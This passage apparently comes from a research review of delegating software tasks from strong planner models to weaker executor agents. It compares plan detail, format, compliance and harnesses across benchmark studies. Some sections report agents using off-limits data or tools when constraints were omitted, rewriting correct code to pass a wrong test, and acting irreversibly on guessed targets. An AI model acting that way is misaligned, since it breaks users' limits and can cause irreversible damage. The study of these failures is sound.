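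Cutting the specification down to its header and user story raised the cost of a run by an estimated 29.7 per cent and the number of turns by 16.4 per cent. The cost rose on all five tasks, by 13 to 24 per cent on four and by 115 per cent on the fifth, which came from the Python library xarray. The average cost increase is uncertain because there were so few tasks. Its 90 per cent interval runs from 5.1 to 58.7 per cent, and a 95 per cent interval just includes zero.

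The same cut lowered the solve rate by an estimated 1.9 points, with an interval from a 7.4-point fall to a 3.6-point rise. The study could hardly have detected a loss of reliability, because Kimi K3 solved four of the tasks at least 98 per cent of the time and the fifth 86 per cent. A seven-point loss would matter a good deal in delegation, since it is almost half the gain from Sonnet's plans in Thangarajah and colleagues' experiment.

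Smékal's first attempt at the experiment suggests that a turn limit can make a run fail when it would otherwise just cost more. The limit was 60 turns, which cut off 112 runs, and runs with sparse specifications were more likely to be cut off. Given 120 turns, 108 of the 112 succeeded. Had Smékal kept the lower limit, sparse specifications would have looked less reliable. A company that limits its executor's turns to control spending would see those failures.

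The acceptance cases were the only section whose removal alone had a credible effect. Without them, the agent took 20.1 per cent more turns at low thinking effort, 4.5 per cent more at high effort and 2.1 per cent more at maximum. Removing the success criteria, which state the same requirement in general terms, made no measurable difference, and neither did removing the requirements, edge cases, assumptions or list of key entities. Raising the effort is an expensive way to make up for missing cases, because a run cost about 12 cents at low effort and 56 cents at maximum.

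The output of the failing tests, given as a description with no explanation, also supports the value of concrete cases. On four of the five tasks, it was the cheapest at low effort of the eleven descriptions that didn't contain the solution. The output lists exactly which results were wrong, but it probably also reveals more about the benchmark's tests than a planner would normally know.

### Why do the two studies disagree?

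The first difference is what the agent could look up. In Chacón Sartori's experiment, the model had to write a new class in one reply, with no project to search and no way to run its code. In Smékal's, Kimi K3 had a whole repository and could run commands. When Smékal removed a detail, the model could often find it in the code, so it took extra turns. Chacón Sartori's follow-up fits this explanation. Showing a single agent the constructor, a piece of existing code, raised its score by 7.3 points with the fullest specification and by 11.7 with signatures only.

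The two studies also removed different information from their specifications. Smékal's shortest specification for the xarray task still states that an operation silently changes the type of some integers, and still includes an instruction to compare the type before and after. The required behaviour is clear, so the agent only has to find the cause. Chacón Sartori's barest specification doesn't make the required behaviour known. Compared with the job queue examples, Smékal's shortest specification is closer to the middle version without its numbered cases than to the one-line request.

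Prior exposure to the benchmark may have widened the difference. Smékal gave the agent no network access and screened each task for leaked solutions, but neither measure removes what a model learned in training. OpenAI found that other models had memorized fixes from this benchmark. If Kimi K3 had too, deleting the sections would have hurt its results less than it would on a private project.

The two results are therefore compatible, and together they support the middle version of the job queue plan. An executor can find `fail_job` with a search, so leaving out its location adds some turns. But it can't find out by searching that the company wants three attempts in total or that a person should review a failed payment, so the planner should state those decisions, preferably as cases that the executor can test. The planner should move towards exact edits only where it already knows the change,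 because otherwise the user pays the planner's higher price for work that the executor could have done.

### Which details help most?

Bug reports offer a larger sample of real instructions. Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026), in *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, labelled the contents of 441 reports in SWE-bench Verified and had three models attempt each one three times. Success was highest for reports that suggested a fix, whether in code or in words. For a fix suggested in words, the *odds ratio* (the factor by which the odds of success change) was 3.16, which would raise a 50 per cent chance of success to about 76 per cent.

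They then took 65 reports that contained every kind of information and deleted one or more kinds at a time. Deleting the suggested fix would lower a 50 per cent chance of success to about 39 per cent, and deleting both the fix and the location of the bug would lower it to about 30 per cent. Deleting the location alone had no significant effect, presumably because a suggested fix usually indicates where to make it. Deleting the steps to reproduce the bug together with the expected behaviour also had no significant effect.

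The suggested fixes in reports helped mainly when they gave the complete solution. Bruno and colleagues compared all 114 suggestions with the real repairs and found that 68 were complete. Removing a complete solution clearly lowered success, while removing a partial one made no difference. A partial fix in a plan may therefore add little to a clear statement of the required behaviour.

Khatib, Mathews and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions in *What Makes a Good Bug Report for an AI Agent?*, which studied 87 repair agents on 433 reports. Agents succeeded more often on reports that included suggested fixes, scripts that reproduce the bug, code from the project or information about the bug's location. The researchers also edited task descriptions from the harder SWE-bench Pro and gave them to two models, Qwen and Gemma. Both did worse without clues to the location, and also without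 the expected behaviour.

The two studies disagree about how much stating the expected behaviour matters. One possible reason is that Bruno and colleagues' main test left the suggested fix and location in the report, and either could make up for the missing statement. But even after they removed both, also removing the expected behaviour and reproduction steps made little further difference. Another possible reason is that the faulty behaviour in an ordinary bug report often implies the correct one, whereas SWE-bench Pro includes more varied work. Many delegated tasks will be new features, which have no faulty behaviour to infer the correct one from, so it is safer to state the expected result explicitly.

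### Can extra detail do harm?

In both studies, success rates were lower for bugs with longer reports. This is weak evidence against detail, because difficult bugs tend to have longer reports. The association remained after Bruno and colleagues adjusted for the size of the repair and human estimates of its difficulty, but such adjustments never capture all of a bug's difficulty.

Experiments on small programming problems provide more direct evidence. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) tested ten models on well-specified and under-specified versions of the same problems. Removing detail sometimes turned a wrong answer into a right one, apparently because particular words in the fuller version had misled the model. The paper concludes that the wording and structure of a description can matter as much as its completeness.

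In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) measured how success changes with the length of the problem description. They gave GPT-4.1 the solution to each problem and had it write a very detailed description, then had another model shorten the text to various word limits. On 164 mostly easy Python problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 28.0 per cent with no description, 79.9 per cent with up to 50 words, 92.1 per cent with up to 200 words and 86.0 per cent with the full text. The final drop is ten problems and could be chance, but the extra text did not help further.

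Harder problems benefited from more detail. On 60 problems that require code to run on several processor cores at once, the same model solved 66.7 per cent with the benchmark's own description, 80.0 per cent with up to 200 words of the new description and 96.7 per cent with the full version. A planner therefore can't use a fixed length for every task. Mentioning an edge case can be the most important line in a plan if the executor would otherwise get it wrong, but is unnecessary if the executor would handle it correctly anyway.

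Chacón Sartori's conflict reports are a more worrying example, because they were accurate and still did harm. In the class that keeps students' grades, the third agent passed 14 of 31 tests when it had only the signatures and the two drafts, and two when it also had a correct list of the conflicts between the drafts. The list showed where the drafts differed but not which was right. This is a single class, and the reports' average effect with signatures only was zero, but a planner that reports problems without resolving them may leave the executor worse off.

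### Does the format matter?

A planner can present the same decisions as numbered steps, a checklist of requirements, *pseudocode* (a program-like outline with conditions and loops) or a prose narrative. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) compared these four formats on web browser tasks, such as finding and buying a suitable product. They used 158 tasks that agents without a separate plan had failed in all 25 attempts. They tested every combination of three models as planner and executor, with five runs per task. The table shows success rates calculated from their results, averaged over the three planners.

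| Executor | Numbered steps (%) | Checklist (%) | Pseudocode (%) | Narrative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 1.6 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 4.7 |

GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini did best with narrative plans on average, and Qwen with checklists. Zambrano and colleagues conclude that the best format depends on the model and isn't always the usual numbered list. But the numbers are too small to choose a format from, because each combination of planner, executor and format succeeded at least once on only 4 to 17 of the 158 tasks, and a few tasks could change the ranking. Gemini's best format also depended on which model wrote the plan.

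Other studies give better evidence that format can matter. In Kumar and colleagues' household experiment, the weaker executor did better with prose than with tags. Khatib and colleagues found that turning lists into running text or deleting section headings could lower the solve rate on software tasks, even when all the information remained. Clear structure seems to help executors, but nobody has shown that any one format is best for weak models writing code.

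### Does a weaker executor need more detail?

None of these studies varies both plan detail and executor strength on repository tasks to test whether a weaker model needs a more detailed plan. Bruno and colleagues come closest, though they removed information from real bug reports rather than plans. They gave results separately for three models, and these don't fit the expectation that weaker models need more detail. MiniMax M2.5, the strongest of the three, appeared to lose the most when they removed the suggested fix and location, and its cost rose by 39 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash appeared to lose the least, and its cost rose by 3 per cent. With only 65 reports, the estimates for individual models are very uncertain.

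Chacón Sartori's results don't show that Haiku needs more detail than Sonnet, either. Working alone, Haiku scored 31.4 points lower with the barest specification than with the fullest, a slightly smaller drop than Sonnet's. But with the full specification, Haiku scored only two points below Sonnet. Haiku 4.5 is the smaller model but also the newer one, and the two were almost equally capable on these tasks, so the experiment could barely test whether a weaker model needs more detail.

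Zi and colleagues compared models of very different strength on short problems. On the multi-core problems, replacing the benchmark's description with four-fifths of the very detailed one raised Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B's score from 30.0 to 42.9 per cent and the 14-billion-parameter version's from 66.7 to 76.7. The gains were similar, and the smaller model still did much worse with the detailed text than the larger one did with the original. The comparison somewhat favours the larger model, because the researchers revised the detailed descriptions until that model could use them.

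The best evidence for the view that weaker models benefit more from detailed plans is Smékal's finding that acceptance cases saved many more turns at low thinking effort than at maximum. A model at low effort may resemble a weaker model in this respect, but it has the same knowledge and coding skill as at maximum effort. Researchers could test this directly by having one planner write the same plan at several levels of detail and giving each version to a weak and a strong executor on the same repository tasks. The tasks would have to be hard enough for both executors to fail often, and four of Smékal's five were not.

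## Do executors follow the plan, and what does a bad plan do?

A solve rate doesn't show whether the executor followed the plan. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) checked this step by step in 21,120 runs. The agents often skipped or reordered parts of the plan, and some of these changes were sensible. Removing one part of the plan sometimes did more harm than removing all of it, though the evidence for this is weaker than you would expect from so many runs.

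The plan was a general workflow for fixing bugs, not a solution to any particular task. Its steps were to find the relevant code (navigation), write a test that shows the bug (reproduction), edit the code (patch) and test the edit (validation). SWE-agent, an open-source harness, includes the plan in its *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. No stronger model wrote it. The results are therefore about how readily a model follows a procedure, and a model might respond quite differently to a plan that names the function to edit.

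### How to measure plan compliance

*Plan compliance* is how closely an executor's actions match the phases and order of its plan. Liu and colleagues wrote a program that assigns each action to a phase. As a check, two of them labelled 320 actions by hand, and they agreed almost perfectly with each other and with the program. Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, combine into an overall score:

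coverage = plan phases that occur ÷ phases in the plan

order = plan phases that first occur in the right relative order ÷ phases in the plan

fidelity = phases in the plan ÷ (phases in the plan + other phases that occur)

compliance = cube root of (coverage × order × fidelity)

The cube root of the product is the geometric mean, which prevents a high score on one measure from fully making up for a low score on another.

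In one of the paper's examples, the agent began writing a reproduction test at step 1, before it had looked at the code. It first navigated at step 5, patched at step 8 and validated at step 10. The plan's order was navigation, reproduction, patching and validation, so the first occurrences in that order are at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing sequence in this list is 1, 8, 10, which covers three of the four phases, so the order score is 3/4. Coverage is 1 because every phase occurred. If the agent did nothing outside the plan, fidelity is also 1 and overall compliance is 0.91.

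Another agent navigated, patched and submitted its work without any tests. It scores 0.5 for coverage and 0.5 for order, because a missing phase also lowers the order score. Its overall score is 0.63.

These measures record whether a phase occurred, not how well the agent did it, so a useless reproduction test earns full credit. Fidelity can also fall because an agent adds a useful step. The plan asks only for new tests, but GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often ran the project's existing tests too, which Liu and colleagues consider useful.

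### What happened when the plan changed

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini, Devstral-small (a 24-billion-parameter coding model), DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model attempted 497 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with the standard plan, with no plan and with six altered versions of the plan. The table shows how the solve rate changed relative to the standard plan. It omits DeepSeek-R1 because many of its runs broke down for a reason unrelated to planning.

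| Change to the plan | GPT-5 mini | Devstral-small | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | Small fall | Small fall | Substantial fall |
| Reproduction removed | Clear fall | Clear fall | Fall |
| Validation removed | Large fall | Smaller fall than without reproduction | Slight fall |
| Existing tests added at start and end | Small fall | Small fall | Larger fall |
| Summary of changes added at end | Little change | Little change | Little change |
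| Reproduction moved after patch | Moderate fall | Moderate fall | 191 to 196 tasks solved |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | Rise | Rise | Rise |

Small changes in this table may be noise, because results varied a lot even when the plan stayed the same. Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times and found statistically significant differences between the runs. GPT-5 mini had the same outcome all three times on 401 of the 497 tasks, DeepSeek-V3 on 323, Devstral-small on 308 and DeepSeek-R1 on 287. When they counted only the tasks with stable outcomes, DeepSeek-V3's gain of five tasks from the reordered plan disappeared, but the benefit of reminders remained.

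### Why might an incomplete plan be worse than none?

GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small did only slightly worse without a plan, but clearly worse with a plan that listed every phase except reproducing the bug. Liu and colleagues conclude that a bad, incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. Their records of the runs show that both models reproduced bugs less consistently with the incomplete plan than with none, apparently because they treated its list of phases as complete. Similarly, a plan for the job queue that lists three edits and no tests might lead an executor to skip tests it would otherwise have run.

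For DeepSeek-V3, however, an incomplete plan seems to have been better than none. The model did substantially worse without a plan but only slightly worse when the plan left out the validation phase. It rarely validated its work unless told to, so the shorter plan didn't suppress an existing habit.

DeepSeek-R1's results should not count as evidence of harm from bad plans. When Liu and colleagues removed reproduction from the plan, the model wrote many of its tool calls as ordinary text instead of in the format SWE-agent expects. The harness returned an error each time and eventually ended the run. This happened on 349 tasks, about 70 per cent of the total. Adding a request for a summary at the end led to the same failure on 413 tasks. That request is unlikely to have made the repair strategy worse, so the model was probably sensitive to some change in the prompt that had little to do with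 the quality of the plan. Liu and colleagues suspect that its training rewarded short-term results too strongly, but they didn't test this.

Bad advice in a plan can also do harm. This probably happened in Wang and colleagues' programming experiment, where Qwen3-4B did worse with a weak planner's plans than with no plan. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, two of the models did worse with incomplete workflows, even though the workflows contained no false statements about the code.

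Extra instructions caused trouble when they came early in the plan. Liu and colleagues added an opening phase for running the project's existing tests. DeepSeek-V3, which didn't normally do this, received long test output before it had found the bug. The researchers think this output led it to set up the test environment and look at irrelevant results. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small normally ran such tests anyway, and their performance dropped little.

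### Does following the plan cause success?

Successful runs of Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan more closely than failed runs did. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about once in 100,000 times for Devstral-small and about 3 per cent of the time for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-V3's successful runs also followed the plan more closely, but that difference could easily be chance. With GPT-5 mini, the failed runs tended to follow the plan more closely, although this could also be chance.

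GPT-5 mini's results show why such a comparison can mislead. On easy tasks, where the issue often gives the bug's location, the model tended to skip reproducing the bug and go straight to the patch. On hard tasks it followed the plan more closely, but failed more often because the tasks were hard. Difficulty therefore affected both compliance and success, so following the plan could look harmful even if it helped.

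The opposite error is possible with DeepSeek-R1. A run that ends early because of malformed tool calls can't complete the later phases, so it fails and scores low on compliance. When the plan had no validation phase, for example, the model's failed runs covered an average of 20 per cent of the remaining phases, while its successful runs covered 55 per cent. The low compliance was probably more a result of runs ending early than the reason they failed.

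Liu and colleagues also conclude that following the standard plan helps all four models. However, they controlled only whether a model received the plan, not whether it followed it, so the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that receiving the plan helps. DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan least, yet its performance fell the most when they removed it, so a plan can apparently help a model that follows it loosely. The two DeepSeek models' runs were shorter without a plan, and Liu and colleagues think the models settled on a solution too early. Fan and colleagues' planning tool may have helped the weak Nemotron model in a similar way, by keeping it working.

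### Why do executors depart from the plan?

Habits from training seem to explain much of this. Even with no plan, Devstral-small usually navigated, reproduced, patched and validated, in that order, while the DeepSeek models mostly just navigated and patched. These habits persisted when the plan contradicted them. When told to patch before writing a reproduction test, Devstral-small often wrote the test first anyway, while DeepSeek-V3, which had no such habit, often went straight to the patch as instructed. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should train models to follow whatever plan they receive. Thangarajah and colleagues' fine-tuning instead taught their executor one particular way of planning and working.

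The plan may also lose influence as the context grows. It appears once at the beginning, and after many steps it is a few lines among thousands of lines of code, test output and error messages. Liu and colleagues therefore tried repeating the plan every five steps. This raised every model's solve rate, and they report that it kept agents from drifting into side issues, such as exploring unrelated directories.

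But the reminders improved compliance only in DeepSeek-V3, whose runs were short, averaging 27 transitions from one action to the next. Devstral-small averaged 179 and already followed the plan's phases closely. If a long context were the main reason models departed from the plan, they should have departed more in longer runs. The reminders may have helped the other models by refocusing them on the bug, without changing which phases they went through. Reminders are therefore easy to try, but reminding a model of a bad plan could presumably do harm.

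The agent also chooses each action largely in response to the latest result. When a test fails or a package is missing, the agent has to respond immediately, and the plan rarely mentions such problems. Responding may distract the agent, as seems to have happened when DeepSeek-V3 ran the existing tests first, or it may be exactly what the task requires.

### When is it right to depart from the plan?

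Each model failed some tasks with the standard plan but solved them without a plan: 34 for GPT-5 mini, 28 for Devstral-small, 23 for DeepSeek-V3 and 11 for DeepSeek-R1. When Liu and colleagues counted only tasks the model had failed in all three runs with the standard plan, the numbers fell to 4, 16, 4 and 7.

Even these smaller numbers could be mostly luck. A model with a one-in-five chance of solving a task fails three times in a row about half the time, and may then succeed on the next attempt whatever its instructions. The experiment without the validation phase gives an idea of how often this happens. Counted the same way, Devstral-small gained 19 tasks in that experiment and GPT-5 mini gained 7, in both cases more than the model gained without a plan. Liu and colleagues attribute these gains to chance because the models still validated their work.

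The runs themselves are better evidence. Liu and colleagues read the runs from cases where a model succeeded only without a plan, and found a recurring problem with the standard plan. It required a reproduction test, but the model wrote an incorrect one and then kept changing its patch to try to pass it. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch.

Such a loop can arise in the job queue. Suppose the company wants three attempts in total, but the executor writes a test that expects three retries after the first attempt. Correct code then fails the test. If the executor trusts the test because the plan required it, it will change the correct code until a job runs four times, following the plan at every step but producing the wrong result. A planner can reduce this risk by supplying the acceptance cases itself, or by telling the executor to check the test against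 the specification before changing the code again.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may also have solved some tasks without a plan because they had memorized the fixes. Partly for this reason, they repeated the experiments on SWE-bench Pro, but the four models solved almost none of its 266 Python tasks, so they kept only the 31 that at least one model had solved with the standard plan. Compliance was 13 per cent lower on average, and much of the work was repeated searching and patching that never reached validation. Solve rates on these 31 tasks can't be compared fairly between plans, because the tasks were chosen for having been solved with the standard plan.

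Instead of following a fixed workflow, an agent can base its plan on experience of the task. In *Self-Abstraction from Grounded Experience for Plan-Guided Policy Refinement* (2025), the agent attempts the task, summarises the important steps and constraints as a short plan, and then tries again with that plan. With GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, this raised the solve rate by a relative 7.2 per cent over the simple mini-swe-agent harness, equivalent to going from 60 per cent to about 64. The method requires a complete extra attempt at the task.

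### Can the harness enforce the plan?

Models often depart from plans they only read, so a harness could control the order of the work instead. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with three runs per task in each condition. Each of the three models wrote its own plan for each task, so these plans were more specific than SWE-agent's workflow. Again, no stronger model was involved.

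In one condition, the model read its plan and then worked in an ordinary loop, where it was free to ignore the plan. DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried out its planned steps in order in 25 per cent of these runs, Qwen3.6-35B in 24 per cent and Gemma-4-26B in 12 per cent. The models generally followed longer plans less often. Qwen kept to the order in 48 per cent of runs with its shortest plans, but in only 14 per cent with plans of six or seven steps. These percentages are rough, because it can be hard to decide whether an action fulfils a planned step. When two people judged 100 runs from the ALFWorld household simulation, they agreed on 71, and the automatic check agreed with each of them about as poorly as they agreed with each other.

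For the other conditions, Oota and colleagues built a separate harness for each of four types of plan. The fixed-plan harness gives the model the steps of a complete plan one at a time and never revises them. The sequential harness lets the model revise the remaining steps after each result. The hierarchical harness divides the task into subgoals and assigns them to subagents that run the same model. The search harness carries out several competing plans, and a judge picks the best result. The table gives solve rates averaged over the three runs.

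| Model | No plan (%) | Plan as text only (%) | Fixed-plan harness (%) | Hierarchical harness (%) | Harness chosen by the model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 44.2 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.7 | 12.6 | 24.7 | 29.0 | 25.7 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 36.0 per cent with its plan as text and 44.2 per cent with the hierarchical harness. Oota and colleagues attribute gains like this to carrying out the plan properly. But holding DeepSeek-V4-Flash strictly to a fixed plan made almost no difference, so most of its gain must have come from something else in the hierarchical harness, such as dividing the work among separate sessions. The two weaker models gained 8 and 12 points from the fixed-plan harness, which is tentative evidence that a weaker executor benefits more from a harness that holds it to the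 plan. But these two models also had more room to improve, and Oota and colleagues limited runs to 24 steps, so any detour left fewer steps to finish the task.

Letting the model choose the harness was less effective than using the hierarchical one for every task. Each model chose some of the four types more often than others, but its choices did not reliably suit the individual tasks better than the same choices shuffled randomly among the tasks.

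Enforcing the order of a plan also doesn't guarantee that the model completes it. On the household tasks, the hierarchical harness always gave the models the plan's steps in order, but they completed the whole plan within the step limit on only 30 to 41 per cent of tasks.

On the household tasks, a high rating from another model that read only the plan was a poor guide to whether the plan would work. Oota and colleagues had this model rate each plan from 0 to 3 without seeing the result. Within each type of plan, the ratings had almost no relationship with success, with correlations no higher than 0.18. Most types had an average rating above 2.4, so there may have been too few really bad plans to test whether the model could spot one.

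## Which decisions should not be left to the weaker model?

Even a detailed plan leaves some decisions to the model that carries it out. Experiments support letting a weak model search code, read files and run tests, even one that could solve almost none of the tasks alone. They give much less support for letting it fill gaps in the instructions. Models of every strength often guess when the instructions omit a goal, a target or a restriction, and there is little evidence so far that stronger models guess better.

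### Mechanical work, investigation and design judgement

Adding retries to the job queue involves three kinds of work. *Mechanical work* includes adding the `attempts` column, copying an edit from the plan and running the existing tests. The instructions determine the result, so the planner can write a check for it in advance. *Investigation* means finding facts about the code, such as which functions mark a job as failed. The planner doesn't have the answer beforehand, but it can check the report against the files. *Design judgement* means making the choices that are still open, such as whether a failed card payment may run again.

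An omission in a weaker model's investigation can accidentally settle a design question. Suppose the weaker model looks for the code that handles failures and reports `fail_job`, with the right file and line, but misses the function that reissues jobs when their workers die. Checking the report reveals no error because everything in it is true, but the stronger model will design the retry limit as if workers never died. The stronger model could ask what happens to a job when its worker dies, but only if it has already thought of that case. Narrow questions are therefore safer to delegate than broad ones, but the stronger model still has to think of them.

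Some design decisions, such as when to raise the attempt count, need engineering skill, and a more capable model will probably handle them better. Others, such as the rule on failed payments, depend on what the company wants, which somebody has to tell even the stronger model.

### A strong lead that writes the code itself

Gu and Lin tested a similar division of labour in their Delegent system, with GPT-6.1-Sol as the lead in Claude Code. The subagents ran on either Qwen3.8-27B or MiniCPM5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model that fits on a laptop. Both are far too weak to replace the lead. Qwen solved five of 30 DeepSWE tasks alone, and MiniCPM solved none.

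In some runs, Sol could delegate any of the work. In others, Gu and Lin instructed it to delegate investigation and verification but make the code changes itself. The instruction also limited subagents' reports to 150 words, banned task lists, and told Sol to check any reported fact before basing a fix on it. The table shows the results on 50 DeepSWE tasks. The first row is Sol alone, running its own subagents, and the cost column covers only the charges for Sol.

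| Model running the subagents | Instruction | Tasks solved, of 50 | Cost relative to Sol alone (%) | Lead's turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | No | 29 | 100 | 84 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | No | 28 | 55 | 101 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | No | 22 | 51 | 90 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | Yes | 34 | 60 | 52 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Yes | 29 | 33 | 46 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | Yes | 30 | 34 | 48 |

With free delegation to the 2-billion-parameter model, Sol solved 22 of 50 tasks, seven fewer than it did alone. With the instruction, it solved 30, one more than alone. Gu and Lin conclude that the instruction keeps the weaker model from lowering Sol's score. That is plausible, but with only 50 tasks, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so even the 16-point rise from 22 to 30 tasks could be due to chance. The instruction also changed several things at once. Sol may have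 done better because it wrote the code itself, because it checked the reports, or because the reports were short.

Gu and Lin claim that delegation causes no loss, but their evidence is stronger against moderate or large losses than against small ones. They also ran the two small models with the instruction on samples from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Over all 175 tasks, Sol solved 138 alone, 138 with Qwen and 139 with MiniCPM. These totals are compatible with a true loss of about five points. The comparison also slightly favours delegation, because Sol did not have the instruction when it worked alone. When Sol had the instruction and ran its own subagents, it solved 34 DeepSWE tasks, four or five more than with the small models. This difference could also be due to chance, but it is the closest test of the effect of replacing strong subagents with weak ones.

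### What did the small models do?

On an average DeepSWE task, Qwen's subagents searched the code 24 times, read about 30 files or parts of files, ran the tests 12 times and ran five scripts of their own. They wrote about four files, nearly all throwaway scripts outside the project. MiniCPM did the same kind of work but needed 106 calls per task, compared with 82 for Qwen. MiniCPM also edited source files in 9 of the 50 runs, so the division between investigating and coding was not strict.

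The briefs show how much judgement each lead kept for itself. One task was to add module-loading options to the interpreter for ABS, a small programming language. Sol asked a subagent to inspect the module loader and identify the functions to change and the relevant tests, without editing anything. Choosing which functions to change is part of the design. When Claude Opus 5.5 led the same task, it asked for facts instead, such as how the interpreter resolves a file path and whether it keeps loaded modules in a cache.

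Opus 5.5 planned before acting and, when working alone, needed only 18 turns per task, compared with Sol's 84. Its briefs averaged 130 words to Sol's 45, and most of the delegated work came before its first edit. Opus solved 34 of the 50 tasks alone and an average of 38 with the small models, but Gu and Lin do not claim this as an improvement because agents' results vary from run to run. The cost fell only to 69 per cent because Opus had less searching and testing to hand over.

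With either small model, Sol's cost per DeepSWE task fell from $2.11 to about 70 cents. Paying a provider to run Qwen would add about ten cents, bringing the total to 38 per cent of the original. Around three-fifths of the saving came from the instruction and two-fifths from the cheaper subagents. Delegation saved less on short tasks. Where Sol alone needed fewer than 25 calls, the typical cost fell only to about 60 per cent of the original, and delegation cost more on 11 per cent of those tasks. Where Sol alone needed more than 200 calls, the cost fell to about a quarter. With Qwen, the median DeepSWE task took 38 minutes instead of 25.

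None of this shows that a 2-billion-parameter model can carry out a plan. In Thangarajah and colleagues' experiment, the weaker model made every edit, so a mistake could go straight into the final code. In Delegent, Sol read each report and normally wrote the solution, so it could catch a mistake or redo the work.

Results are less encouraging when the small model writes the code. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) compared a strong model working directly with the same model delegating implementation to small open models. Working directly had the lowest strong-model cost per verified success in all five task categories. In a second set of tasks, delegating to a Nemotron model cost about 8.6 times as much as working directly. Using the strong model to specify, review and rescue the work can cost more than using it to write the code. Gu and Lin also cite a study by Samway and colleagues that found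 cheap models worthwhile as planners but not as implementers.

### What happens when instructions are incomplete?

The lead in Delegent had the benchmark's full task description. Users often provide less, and so do models that write briefs for other models. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond to particular gaps. It used 48 tasks, such as repairing software, setting permissions and writing reports, and made one type of information ambiguous or missing at a time: the *goal* (the required result), the *context* (the inputs and tools needed to produce it) or the *constraints* (the limits on what the agent may do). In one missing-goal version, the request names a file but omits that the user wants to know how many lines it has.

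Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. Nobody answered the agents' questions. In the table, *completion* means the agent did the original task, and *compliance* means it obeyed the original constraints, including any the request left out. Success requires both completion and compliance.

| Instructions | Completion (%) | Compliance (%) | Success (%) | Tokens per run (thousands) | Runs with a question (%) |
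|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | 106.9 | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 126.7 | 13.2 |
| Missing goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 119.5 | 31.8 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 181.1 | 11.7 |
| Missing context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 166.0 | 15.6 |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 125.9 | 5.8 |
| Missing constraints | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 138.1 | 4.9 |

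Without a clear goal, most agents did not complete the task, though an agent that can't know what the user wants may be right to stop. Gaps in the context raised token use by about 62 per cent on average, probably because agents had to find and compare possible sources. They also cut completion rates to between 21 and 30 per cent, so the extra searching usually didn't make up for the missing context.

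Missing constraints are the most worrying gap for delegation because the work still looks finished. Without them, agents completed nearly as many tasks as with full instructions, but often used off-limits data or tools. A test of the final output would not catch this. In the job queue, if the plan omits the rule on payments, the executor could write retries that pass every general test and still charge customers twice.

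The zero for missing constraints is partly due to the wording. In Huang and colleagues' meeting-scheduling example, the full request forbids opening private profiles. The version with missing constraints omits this ban and also invites the agent to use any "readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that did so would break the hidden rule. The ambiguous version is somewhat fairer because it keeps a ban on clearly secret material, but it still describes the private profile as relevant. Across all tasks, fewer than half of the runs with ambiguous constraints complied.

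Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, provide results on software. They deleted one or two pieces of information from 75 SWE-bench Pro tasks to make 100 incomplete versions. Four models had three attempts at each, and one success was enough. On average, the models solved 91 per cent of the original tasks and 73 per cent of the incomplete versions. The scores also depended on what was missing:

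| Information removed | Average solved, four models (%) |
|---|---|
| Goal | 61 |
| Constraint | 75 |
| Context, such as special terms and business rules | 81 |
| Input, such as a file or its location | 84 |

These groups overlap because some tasks lost two pieces of information, and the context group is small. The ranking still fits the earlier evidence on plan detail. The damage is smaller than in AM-Bench, partly because Pu and colleagues deliberately included many versions with harmless gaps and gave the models three chances.

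The two studies seem to disagree about vague wording. Huang and colleagues found that missing information did more harm than ambiguous information, while Pu and colleagues found the opposite in a side experiment on office tasks. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6 per cent of tasks when they deleted a detail and 19.2 per cent when they replaced it with a vague phrase. The results probably differ because Huang and colleagues' ambiguous requests still contained useful clues, while a phrase such as "the file" contains almost none and may hide the fact that a detail is missing. The planner should therefore mark any unsettled detail as undecided instead of using an adjective like "appropriate".

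### Acting on the wrong object

A wrong guess about the target can do irreversible damage. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this with 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old branch or restarting a service. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it named the target, and whether a mistake would affect a shared or production system. The environment stayed the same across versions, and the agents could run commands without confirmation. A program compared the state of the environment before and after each run.

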